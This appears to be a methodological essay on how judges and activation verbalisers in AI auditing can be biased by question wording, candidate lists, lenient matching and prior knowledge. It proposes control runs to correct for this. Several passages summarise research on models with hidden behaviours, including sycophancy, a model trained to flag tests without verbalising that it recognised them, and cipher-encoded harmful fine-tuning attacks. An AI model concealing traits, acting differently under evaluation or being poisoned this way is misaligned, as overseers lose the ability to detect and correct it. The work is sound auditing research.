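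The choice of neutral question matters just as much. Parikh's models said "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the prompt also mentioned Willow, because they more often answered "no" for both names. They said "yes" to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7 points compared with the first question, 1 point when the prompt had both names, and 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh counts only the "yes" answers because a "no" may also be a refusal to choose. For the owl student, letting the judge answer "can't tell" would at least separate uncertain answers from denials.

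### What an open question can miss

Leading questions can push a judge either way, but open questions can have drawbacks too, as Jo (2026) shows in *Committed Before Reasoning*. The experiment used one of Karvonen and colleagues' verbalisers, which they call activation oracles. The studied model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking.

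Jo took 16 replies that recommended walking and copied the activations from the point where each one stated the recommendation. This should have been easy, because the answer was in the text that produced the activations. With the activations and the method of inserting them held fixed, only the question to the verbaliser changed:

| Question | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
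| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

If the researcher had asked only the first question, she would probably have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer. In an earlier version with five readings per reply, the verbaliser said at least four times out of five that there was no answer for 10 of the 16 replies, so it wasn't guessing at random.

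A closed question can also elicit a default answer. Jo asked it about activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes, where neither walking nor driving was relevant. The verbaliser still chose, and 19 of its 23 clear answers were "drive". At that rate, it would have answered "walk" for about 3 of the 16 replies, so the 11 "walk" answers are evidence that it was reading something from the activations. But if the studied model had recommended driving, a verbaliser that ignored the activations would have looked accurate. A question about owls needs the same check on unrelated activations, because a verbaliser that answers "owls" by default will appear to succeed on the owl student.

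Jo calls the activation results preliminary. They come from one model and one question. With 16 replies, the gap between 7 and 11 could be chance, though the gap between 2 and 11 is hard to explain that way. Jo suggests that two-way questions are close to the verbaliser's training examples, while open questions about a coming answer are unlike them. If so, an open question might hurt a describer that reads text much less. The experiment also tested only an answer in the text, and a trait acquired in training is presumably harder to read.

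A balanced closed question doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a special symbol to its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", and averaged the oracles' scores over both orders of the options to offset any preference for the first or last. The scores still didn't reliably predict which replies would contain the symbol.

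Jo advises running a positive control, a case where the answer is known, for every wording. For the owl student, the control could be the original model with a system prompt instructing it to love owls. If "What has changed in this model?" doesn't produce owls even there, the researcher can learn very little from a "none" for the student. She can still ask the open question first and a closed one in a separate run, as long as she doesn't treat the closed one as discovery, because it already contains the answer she is looking for. A list of candidate traits would have the same problem.

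### Small changes to a verbaliser's question

Even rewordings that add no hint can change a verbaliser's answer. In an appendix to their comparison of verbalisers, Li and colleagues paraphrased questions about currencies, athletes and other facts in four ways each, for example by replacing "official currency" with "legal tender". Accuracy fell by 0.044 on average for the trained verbaliser and by 0.014 for the untrained method, Patchscopes. The smaller drop may not mean that Patchscopes is more robust, because it was right only about a tenth of the time to begin with at the single layer they used. Some drops were much larger than these averages, and one paraphrase of the question about which country a food comes from cut performance by as much as 60%.

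They then added wrong suggestions, some tentative ("I think the official currency is…, but I'm not sure") and some firm ("The official currency must be…"). Accuracy fell further, especially for the trained verbaliser. In one example, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin. The trained verbaliser corrected a tentative suggestion of the forint and named the New Zealand dollar, but when given a firm suggestion of the shekel, it answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel".

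This is direct evidence that a suggestion in the question can override what a verbaliser reads, although it concerns facts and not traits acquired in training. Li and colleagues also noticed that the verbaliser was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a familiar subject, such as the United States, than about a less familiar one, such as Ukraine, presumably because it could check the familiar ones against its own knowledge. It has no such knowledge of whether a particular student model loves owls, so it may be less likely to reject a wrong suggestion about that.

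## Naming the suspected trait and listing candidates

A researcher can also use the describer's instructions to name the trait she suspects, as in "We believe that this model loves owls", or to list it among other candidates, as in "Which of these does the model prefer: owls, eagles, wolves or dolphins?" In both cases the describer no longer has to come up with owls from the evidence, which is usually the hard part.

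Hu and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) all evaluated describers on models with hidden traits, withholding the trait from the describer and showing it only to the matcher. They measured how often a describer finds a trait unaided, but not how much a hint would have raised that rate. The closest measurements come from other tasks, such as Kim and colleagues' questions about documents, where naming a wrong category lowered accuracy. The effects on describers of naming a suspected trait or listing candidates are inferred from such tasks and from simple arithmetic.

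### What a list leaves out

Suppose that a describer has read the owl student's 200 answers and found very little in them. If it could put its uncertainty into numbers, it might give owls 2%, eagles 1%, wolves and dolphins 0.5% each, and 96% to everything else, including "nothing unusual". To an open question, it should answer "none". With a list of those four animals and no other option, it has to divide the whole probability among them:

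$$P(t\mid E,\text{list})=\frac{P(t\mid E)}{\sum_{u\in\text{list}}P(u\mid E)}$$

Owls now get 50%, although they are still only twice as likely as eagles and the evidence hasn't changed. The describer's answer has changed from "none" to "owls", and a researcher who expected owls will probably take that as confirmation. With a "none of these" option, the describer could assign the missing 96% to it.

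A list also raises the chance of being right by luck. A describer that ignores the evidence and picks one of $k$ candidates at random is right in $1/k$ of cases, or 25% with four. If it recognises the trait in a share $s$ of cases and guesses evenly in the rest, its accuracy is

$$A=s+\frac{1-s}{k}$$

If the describer guesses evenly among four candidates whenever it doesn't recognise the trait, an accuracy of 55% means that it recognised the trait 40% of the time. This correction for guessing fails if the guesses are uneven. If the describer defaults to "owls", as Jo's verbaliser usually defaulted to "drive", the corrected recognition rate for owl students will be 100%.

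A describer choosing from a list also can't report a trait that isn't on it. When Hu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved eagles, mixed with unrelated numbers, some of the copies gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal. An open description could mention this, but a describer choosing among owls, eagles, wolves and dolphins would have to ignore it or file it under one of those animals.

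Hu and colleagues used a closed list in an experiment on attacks that hide harmful training data in a cipher. The attacker teaches a model the cipher with 20,000 harmless examples, then fine-tunes it on 317 harmful examples written in that cipher. SALVE recovers system prompts that fit the harmful batch, and a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gives each prompt one of three labels: explicit harmful instructions, reference to harmful topics, or generic. The judge sees only the recovered text, but the labels show that the researchers are looking for harm.

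The label "reference to harmful topics" is broad enough to cover instructions to *avoid* harm. The judge gave it to a prompt, recovered from a Gemma model, that told an assistant to be helpful and harmless and to avoid hate speech and illegal activities. Even such a prompt is some evidence of the attack, because when Hu and colleagues ran the same search on models that had never learned the cipher, for which the data should be noise, the prompts were generic in all but one case. But the judge would have labelled a love of owls "generic" whether or not the model had learned it.

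### Reading weak evidence with the trait in mind

Naming the suspected trait can lead a describer to treat weak evidence as support, because it then searches for that trait. Suppose that 1% of an ordinary model's answers contain something owlish, such as a remark about night hunting or a wise old bird. The chance that at least one of 200 answers does is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. A describer not given the name would probably pass over a single remark like that, but one searching for owls will usually find something to cite, even in the control model's answers. The quotation will be genuine, so checking it against the answers won't reveal the problem.

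In one measurement, Minder and colleagues gave a judge this kind of help. They ran a fine-tuned model and the original on the same unrelated web text and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They then used Patchscopes to turn the average difference into a ranked list of tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments", "options", "high" and "should".

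GPT-5-mini marked which of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. It was given a description of the training objective and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English ones. A judge that knows the topic is finance can fairly count "options", but it may also count "high", though neither word would suggest finance without that knowledge.

At the best position in the text, 20% to 80% of the tokens counted as relevant, depending on the model and the type of training. Some of them would look relevant to any judge that knew the topic. Minder and colleagues therefore computed the same score for tokens from each model's ordinary activations, without the subtraction. They excluded one group of models from the comparison because Patchscopes returned many coding tokens at the very start of the text, which inflated the scores.

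### How many guesses the describer gets

A describer that must find the trait unaided can still be lucky, especially if it may guess more than once. If each guess names the true trait by luck with probability $p$, and the guesses are independent, at least one of $n$ guesses succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.1$, five guesses succeed 41% of the time:

| Chance per guess | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 10 guesses |
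|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |

Real guesses aren't independent. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, five rewordings of the same idea have a success rate near 10%, while five guesses of which at most one can be right reach 50%. A describer that spreads its guesses widely therefore gains a little more from luck than the formula suggests.

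In AuditBench, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until the investigator has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to ten predictions. A classifier checks whether any of them captures the model's hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write varied texts for the studied model to continue.

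Without control models, nobody can say exactly how much of the 35.5% is luck, but the results limit how large that share could be. If each guess had a 10% chance of being right by luck, ten guesses would have succeeded 65% of the time, more than any tool achieved. Success also depended on the evidence. When the investigator could also read summaries of automated test conversations, it identified the behaviour called "Defer To Users" in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but "Animal Welfare" in only 37 instead of 60. The investigator had ten guesses in both conditions, so a fixed amount of luck can't explain changes in opposite directions. Because every tool gets the same ten guesses, AuditBench can still compare tools fairly well.

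A list of candidates would have ruined even that comparison, because an investigator that saw the names of all 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would succeed in 10/14 of its runs, or 71%, without asking the studied model any questions.

### What counts as a match

Since the matcher has the true trait in front of it, it can easily read that trait into a vague description. Suppose the describer writes "this model is warm towards animals", and the true trait is a love of owls. The description isn't wrong, but it would fit the students of cat-loving, dog-loving and whale-loving teachers equally well, and probably many ordinary assistants too. A matcher that accepts it is giving credit for the general subject, not for the trait. (Comparing the same description with other models' traits would expose this.)

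A lenient matcher also makes success by chance more common. Suppose a guess names owls by luck 2% of the time, and the matcher wrongly accepts 8% of the guesses that miss. The chance of success per guess rises from 2% to about 10%, and the chance of at least one success in five guesses rises from about 10% to about 40%.

How much gets through depends on the method of matching. If the true trait is a love of owls, the likely verdicts are:

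| Description | Search for "owl" | Lenient yes/no matcher | Scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It loves owls." | match | match | 5 |
| "It is warm towards animals." | no match | may pass | partial credit at most |
| "It is fond of birds that hunt at night." | no match | match | partial credit |
| "I found no love of owls." | match | no match | 1 |

The denial in the last row is a problem only if the describer's prompt names the trait, because the describer otherwise has little reason to deny finding owls. If the prompt suggests owls and the describer finds none, it may well write that denial, and a word search will count it as a success.

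### Word search in SALVE

Hu and colleagues could use a word search safely because SALVE never receives an animal's name or a list of animals. SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them so that the model predicts the teacher's number sequences as well as possible. People can't read these vectors, so SALVE then prompts the same model, with the vectors in place, to repeat its system prompt in words.

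The model often answers this request with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations of each of four partial prompts and keeps four of the results, based only on how well they predict 256 training examples. It then returns the partial or complete prompt that fits the examples best.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number data from each of four teachers, whose trait was a love of cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They searched each recovered prompt for the animal's name or a close synonym, such as "owlet" for owls. The right animal appeared in 18 of the 20 prompts, including all five for owls. It never appeared in the output of seven other methods, each run 20 times, so SALVE's matches are unlikely to be luck.

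Another check tested the prompts without relying on anyone's reading of them. With a recovered prompt as its system prompt, the model named the target animal in 88% of its answers on average, compared with 5% under the default prompt and 98% under the teacher's real one. LARGO, the older method that produced the "Bumblebee like birds" prompt, ran five times on the owl data, and its prompts led the model to name owls in only 2% of answers. A matcher that accepted the bumblebee prompt would therefore probably have been too generous.

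Word search worked less well in another experiment, where Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector to its activations. SALVE named the animal in 22 of 108 runs, but a word search ignores meaning, and some of the prompts counted as successes express no preference. One counted for dogs asks whether the reader agrees that owners should spay or neuter their dogs. Another, counted for eagles, contains a repetitive list beginning "Eagle, Owl, Falcon, Hawk", so it would have counted as a success for owls too.

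In 36 more runs, SALVE's candidates included one that named the animal, but SALVE returned a different candidate. Counting those runs as successes would raise the success rate from 20% to 54%. It would also credit SALVE for a match in any of several hundred candidates per run instead of only the one it returned, and common words such as "dog" might well appear by chance in that many candidates. Hu and colleagues rightly report the 36 runs separately, as near misses.

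### A yes/no matcher with charitable rules

Sycophancy and malice can't be identified by searching for a single word, so Hu and colleagues used judge models for these traits. They started from 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For sycophancy, they selected the 25,000 pairs in which a sycophantic system prompt most increased a model's preference for the reply already marked as better. For malice, they did the same with a prompt describing an evil AI. They also drew 25,000 pairs at random as a control. They ran SALVE three times on each dataset with each of five models.

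The describer then made its five predictions from each recovered prompt. Its instructions named no trait and listed no candidates. They described the dataset as unknown and the recovered prompts as "noisy but suggestive evidence". In a separate call, the matcher received the true trait and the five predictions, but not the recovered prompt. Its instructions didn't indicate whether the data were selected or random. Its matching rules were charitable and included an instruction to overlook minor differences in specificity.

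Hu and colleagues repeated both steps ten times per prompt and took the share of accepted runs as its score:

| Trait | Selected data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.65 | about 0.03 |
| Misalignment | 0.75 | 0 |

The random data got the same five guesses and the same lenient matcher, so the comparison is good evidence that the selected data carried the traits. It also shows that the matcher didn't accept every guess.

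Individual scores are harder to interpret. A prompt from the sycophancy data about a nice, funny friend who would help with anything scored 0.8. Another that began "It's me, a friend" and recommended a movie scored 0.1, and one that asked for the tone of an excited friend scored 0. The 0.8 may be fair, since a sycophantic assistant resembles an overeager friend. But the score depends on two judges. Either the describer predicted sycophancy in eight of ten runs, or it sometimes predicted something like excessive friendliness and the matcher counted that as a match. Separate verdicts on each prediction would show which happened.

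The control also doesn't show how often a friendly prompt would pass if the training data had nothing to do with sycophancy, because none of the random-data prompts was friendly. Most were dry, such as a system menu, a coding interview and several plain descriptions of an assistant.

The empty control prompt scored 0.4 for sycophancy, which suggests roughly how often guessing alone can succeed. If the five guesses were independent, that score corresponds to a chance of about 10% per guess. The score comes from only ten runs, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.74. The empty prompt did not steer the guesses towards any topic, whereas a prompt about a coding interview would have drawn them towards coding. The average control rate of 0.03 may therefore understate how often guesses succeed by luck when a recovered prompt has almost no content.

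### A graded scale for the activation-difference agent

Minder and colleagues used a scale instead of a yes/no decision. They started from the same difference in activations, averaged at each token position:

$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of }\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token position $j$ in a middle layer, and the average runs over 10,000 unrelated texts. They did this for the first five positions. Besides turning the result into tokens with Patchscopes, they added a scaled copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist. This exaggerates whatever the training changed. The model trained to love cats put a "cozy cat coffee" into the joke.

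The describer was an agent built on GPT-5. It received the token lists and, for each request, one answer with the added difference and one without. It could then test its hypotheses by sending up to five more prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Its instructions explained how to interpret the token lists and the exaggerated answers, and warned that the behaviour might be subtle or hidden, but gave no hint about the subject of the training. The baseline was a black-box agent that saw only normal answers to the same 20 requests but could send up to 50 prompts of its own.

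A grader, GPT-5-mini, received the true training objective, the agent's description and a scale from 1 to 5, with criteria that depended on the type of training. For models trained on false facts, naming the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts. For models trained on harmful advice, naming the field, such as medicine, or noticing that the advice was bad was enough for a 2. For the cat model, the top grade required the description to state that the model had learned to love cats, so a description such as "warm towards animals" couldn't get full marks.

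The experiment covered 33 models: 20 trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six on a game of hinting at a secret word, and the single cat model. Each agent examined each model five times. The choice of passing grade made an enormous difference:

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
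| Black-box, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

If Minder and colleagues had asked for a lenient yes or no, they might have reported only something like the first column. The grades show that the agent usually found the subject but found the details much less often, and that the agent with activation differences did better at either cut-off. The paper's claim that this agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details is shakier, because the ratio divides by a rate of about 1%, which a few extra successes would change a lot.

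The cat model is the closest of these to the owl student, and the agent identified its preference for cats without sending any further prompts. This is encouraging for open describers, since nobody had mentioned animals. But the result comes from only one model, which Minder and colleagues chose because it was the only openly available one with a reliable preference.

To check whether the choice of grader mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the descriptions, three times each, and a statistical model showed no credible difference between graders. That rules out one unusually generous grader, but all the graders saw the true objective and used the same criteria, so they could all be lenient in the same way.

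Comparison with the black-box agent doesn't test for shared leniency, because that agent was also describing models that had the trait. Another experiment by Minder and colleagues provides a better check. They mixed ordinary web text into the training data, which weakened the traces in the activations. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged above 2, so the graders evidently didn't give high marks just because they knew the right answer.

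## What the judge expects without being told

A describer may report a love of owls even if nothing in its prompt points to owls. Its training data may include papers on subliminal learning, where owls are a standard example. It may also infer from fifty answers about favourite animals that the researcher is looking for an animal. And it can draw on what it has learned about the common faults of language models. Sycophancy, for example, is a reasonable guess about almost any assistant, which is presumably why Hu and colleagues' describer could report it when given an empty prompt.

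The cue effect can't detect expectations of this kind. A describer that answers "owls" to everything, with or without the cue, has a cue effect of zero. To find out what the judge already expects, a researcher has to keep the prompt constant and change the evidence.

The experiments closest to this tested verbalisers on facts and tested agents on model internals, so applying their results to a describer of the owl student is an extrapolation.

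### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalisers work. Each item is a simple fact, such as the currency of a country, the sport an athlete plays or the constellation a star belongs to. For a currency item, the studied model reads a text that mentions the country. The verbaliser, a copy of the same model, receives the activations and has to name the currency.

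An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text and got no worked examples (a zero-shot baseline) matched the trained verbaliser's score of 0.64 with Llama and beat its score with Ministral. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations that wasn't already in the text.

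The verbaliser must have used the activations to some extent, because they were its only source of information about which country the text was about. But it could have taken only the country from them and supplied the currency from its own training data. Its answer would then be the same whatever the studied model had learned about the currency.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at one layer. Given the activations of every token, the model recovered unfamiliar texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. Given only the last token's activation, it kept the sentence's structure but got details wrong. For example, a move "into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became a move to the Emirates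 Stadium in the same year.

In the inversion experiment, an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the full reconstructions, without seeing any activations. It again averaged 0.64. The trained verbaliser did better on the two kinds of question about athletes and worse on where foods come from (0.45 against 0.59). The experiment shows that a verbaliser *could* succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from that, but doesn't show that it does. This is a reason to collect the owl student's activations from texts that don't mention animals.

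### When the verbaliser and the studied model know different things

A better test needs facts that only one of the two models knows. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and fine-tuned the studied model on these texts. The studied model then read only "My name is…" with a person's name, and the verbaliser had to supply the facts about that person.

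The data had three versions. In the plausible version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and facts are made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

With Llama, the trained verbaliser named the right country for 72% of the plausible people, 3% of the shuffled ones and none of the fantasy ones. On the fantasy data, both the verbaliser and Patchscopes scored 0.00 for all six kinds of fact. But the studied model had learned those facts. When Li and colleagues had it complete sentences about them, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music.

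On the shuffled data, the verbaliser gave the country from the plausible version for 94% of these people, even though the studied model had not learned that version. A researcher who tested only the plausible version would have wrongly taken the 72% result as evidence that the verbaliser could read what training had added.

Li and colleagues also reversed the situation. They trained a verbaliser on a larger set of fantasy facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. A verbaliser that reported only what the studied model knew would score 0. The table compares its accuracy in this test with its accuracy when both models had learned fantasy facts:

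| Fact | Patchscopes, both know | Patchscopes, only verbaliser knows | Trained, both know | Trained, only verbaliser knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

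On average, the verbalisers did no worse when the studied model had not learned the facts. The comparison is rough, because the "both know" test used people who were absent from the verbaliser's training data, while the other test apparently included some who were in it. Some of the accuracy is also luck, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets a separate try for each of the verbaliser's layers. Even so, the scores in the "only verbaliser knows" columns are not evidence about the studied model.

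Karvonen and colleagues responded with a more encouraging result. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and asked their own verbalisers open questions. On the three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without verbaliser training to about 14% with the full training. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the choice of training data made no clear difference. They argue that 14% may not be far below what is possible, since Li and colleagues got only 25% on related data from a simple classifier trained directly on activations.

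Training probably taught these verbalisers to read something from the activations, but it may also have made them better at guessing. The untrained verbaliser received the activations too, so its 5% is not a score for guessing without evidence. Running the trained verbaliser on a model that had never learned about these people would show how well it does by guessing alone.

### Published findings recalled from memory

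Interpretability agents, which run experiments on a model's components and explain what they do, have a similar problem when the answer has already been published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits (groups of components that together carry out one task) that human researchers had already explained. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions with one from the published analysis. The agent agreed with the experts often enough to seem competitive with them.

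One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. Claude listed components by layer and number, including all three that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and all four that suppress the wrong one. It also added two wrong components to another group. GPT-5 recalled parts of the circuit too, so published findings could influence both the description and the matching.

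Readers of the agent's reports could not easily have noticed that Claude recognised the task. Claude never mentioned it during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. It also made mistakes about components whose functions it could recite when asked. Errors and different wording therefore don't show that a judge worked from the evidence.

Claude could also guess findings that it didn't remember. Another circuit tracks which object is in which box. Given only the circuit's name and one example sentence, Claude said in every run that it didn't know the published result, but it often described a broadly similar procedure. Much of that procedure can be inferred from the task, since any model that solves it has to link objects to boxes, find the right box and retrieve its contents. A describer that sees fifty questions about favourite animals gets similar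 help from the questions.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results for the Mary and John circuit with randomly rearranged versions of the same numbers:

$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{original}+\alpha\times\text{rearranged}$$

Accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy. Below that level accuracy hardly fell, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

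The second explanation is quite plausible. Suppose a component puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name in each of ten prompts. At $\alpha=0.7$, the name keeps at least 0.27 every time. The rearranged part adds a larger peak of 0.63, but if the rearrangement differs between prompts, that peak lands on a different word each time, so comparing the prompts would still reveal the name. Li and colleagues' shuffled facts are a sharper test because memory and evidence lead to different answers there.

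This case suggests that judges also use what they have read about owl-loving students or about models that turn misaligned after narrow training. However, GPT-5.4-mini never named the animal when Hu and colleagues showed it number data, so if it remembered the owl papers, the format alone didn't trigger that memory. A describer asked directly for a hidden preference might respond differently. Researchers can at least ask the judge what it knows about models trained on number sequences, as Haklay and colleagues did.

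### Running the judge without the evidence

For any judge, the practical control is to keep the prompt the same, remove the evidence or replace it with evidence that can't contain the trait, and count how often the judge still names the trait. The evidence accounts for $A-g$, where $A$ is the rate with the real evidence and $g$ is the rate without it. For example, if the describer names owls in 60 of 100 runs on the owl student's answers and in 15 of 100 runs on the control model's answers, the evidence accounts for 45 percentage points.

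That difference slightly understates how often the describer recognised the trait, because in some of those runs it would have said "owls" anyway. The correction for guessing from a list applies here too, with the measured rate $g$ in place of $1/k$, and gives the share $s$ of runs in which the describer recognised the trait:

$$s=\frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

Here $s$ is 53%. Because $g$ is a measured rate, the correction also works for a judge that favours one answer. If the judge always says "owls", $g$ is 1 and the formula gives no result, which is correct because such a judge's answers carry no information.

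The formula works only if the judge guesses the same way with and without evidence, so it matters whether the evidence is removed or replaced. In Hu and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the score for selected data was 0.65. Subtracting the score for random data leaves 0.62, but subtracting the score for an empty prompt leaves only 0.25, because an empty prompt doesn't steer the judge's guesses away from common faults. For the owl student, the control model's answers to the same questions are usually the better replacement, because they keep the format and its hints. An empty run still shows which traits the judge guesses by default.

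*RealClawBench* (2026) shows how much evidence can matter to a judge deciding whether an AI agent has completed a task. With tool summaries, automated checks and other records of the work, the judge's verdict matched the human label in 81.5% of cases, compared with 31.7% when it saw only the task, the scoring rules and the agent's final output. The judge scored finished work, not traits acquired in training, and the final output is itself some evidence, so 31.7% isn't a pure measure of expectation.

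*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used replacement on models closer to the owl student. Each of 20 copies of a base model had learned to hide one secret word, such as "moon" or "book". The verbaliser described how each copy's activations differed from the original model's, using neutral texts and a fixed prompt that gave no hint of the word. The researchers then counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of the other copies. Most secret words were much more common in descriptions of the copy that hid them. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up often for every copy, so the verbaliser's high success rates on those words are mostly due to how often it uses them anyway.

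The same check helped when Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded a verbaliser for naming secret words. On seven copies that they had kept out of this training, the verbaliser based on Qwen2.5-7B named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. Wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the training probably did not just teach it to mention more nouns.

Since "book" and "moon" have such different baselines, a researcher needs to measure $g$ separately for each trait, allowing as many guesses as the method being tested gets. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama no activations and let it guess the shuffled facts as many times as Patchscopes could. It was right 19% of the time for sports and for board games, but never for foods or drinks. Patchscopes scored 24% on sports, 27% on board games, 0% on foods and 1% on drinks, so most of its apparent success was probably luck.

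An answer's wording doesn't show whether it is a guess. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama, and its answers were fluent but mostly wrong. When asked about a text on a battalion in Vietnam, it replied that a new species of butterfly came from Australia.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* that verbalisers' answers come with no measure of confidence. They compared five ways of estimating confidence on models with secret words. The best was to have the verbaliser score every possible word, which requires the researcher to list the words in advance. Such scores would also allow a finer correction. If the verbaliser gives owls a probability of 25% without the evidence and 40% with it, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, so the evidence favours owls by 2:1. This recovers the likelihood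 ratio, which a written description doesn't show, provided that the verbaliser's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Laubrock's results give reason to doubt that they do.

Instructing the judge to discount generic answers is a weaker substitute for a run on control models, because it relies on the judge to recognise generic statements instead of measuring which ones are generic. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an instruction when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide whether a tool's output pointed to a model's hidden behaviour. The judge had to answer "no" if the output contained only vague terms that would fit many behaviours.

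### Invented traits and rare words

Another way to reduce guessing is to choose a trait the judge wouldn't expect. If a describer reports that a model loves Zephyrball, and nothing in its prompt mentions the game, it almost certainly got the name from the evidence. Word matching can still count a wrong answer as correct. With Ministral, Patchscopes scored slightly above zero on the fantasy facts only because an answer happened to appear inside a longer word.

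A failure to name an invented trait is harder to interpret. The verbaliser may have detected nothing in the activations, or it may have detected something it had no word for. Li and colleagues taught it the invented words in the test where both models had learned the facts. Doing so removes this ambiguity but makes guessing possible again.

Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned verbalisers with blind spots for particular concepts, and notes that a verbaliser may replace the right word with a close associate. For example, it might describe a model that loves axolotls as one that loves salamanders. Subtracting a baseline can't correct for such misses, so a test should use many words.

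Invented traits also differ from the ones that matter most in practice. Researchers want to detect sycophancy or a tendency to give harmful advice, and a judge would guess those traits without evidence. A describer that finds Zephyrball has shown that it can read the evidence, but it may still call every model sycophantic. Training a model on an invented game may also leave an unusually clear trace. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their test models each changed in only a few ways, while real training changes many things at once. In the owl student's case, a preference for an invented animal might not pass through number sequences at all, since Egan and colleagues couldn't transmit even a preference for giraffes through news summaries.

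Shuffled facts are a reasonable compromise because they use real words in combinations that the judge wouldn't expect. The equivalent for subliminal learning is to train several students on different ordinary animals, including some that papers rarely use. A describer that always answers "owls" would then be right about only one student.

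## Labels, earlier verdicts and stated hypotheses in the judge's prompt

A judge seldom sees the owl student's 200 answers alone. The prompt may also include the heading "fine-tuned model", a report in which a previous auditor found owls, or a project summary that ends "we expect transfer". A script that pastes whole records into the prompt will include these even if nobody means them as hints.

The heading identifies which model went through the training, the report gives someone else's answer to the same question, and the summary states the result the researchers expect. Experiments on all three mostly used judges that score or compare texts, so applying their results to judgments about learned traits is an extrapolation.

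### Source and condition labels

*The Silent Judge* tested labels by swapping them between fixed answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. In one run, the prompt dated the first text of every pair to 2025 and the second to 1950. In another, the dates were swapped. The dates were invented, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

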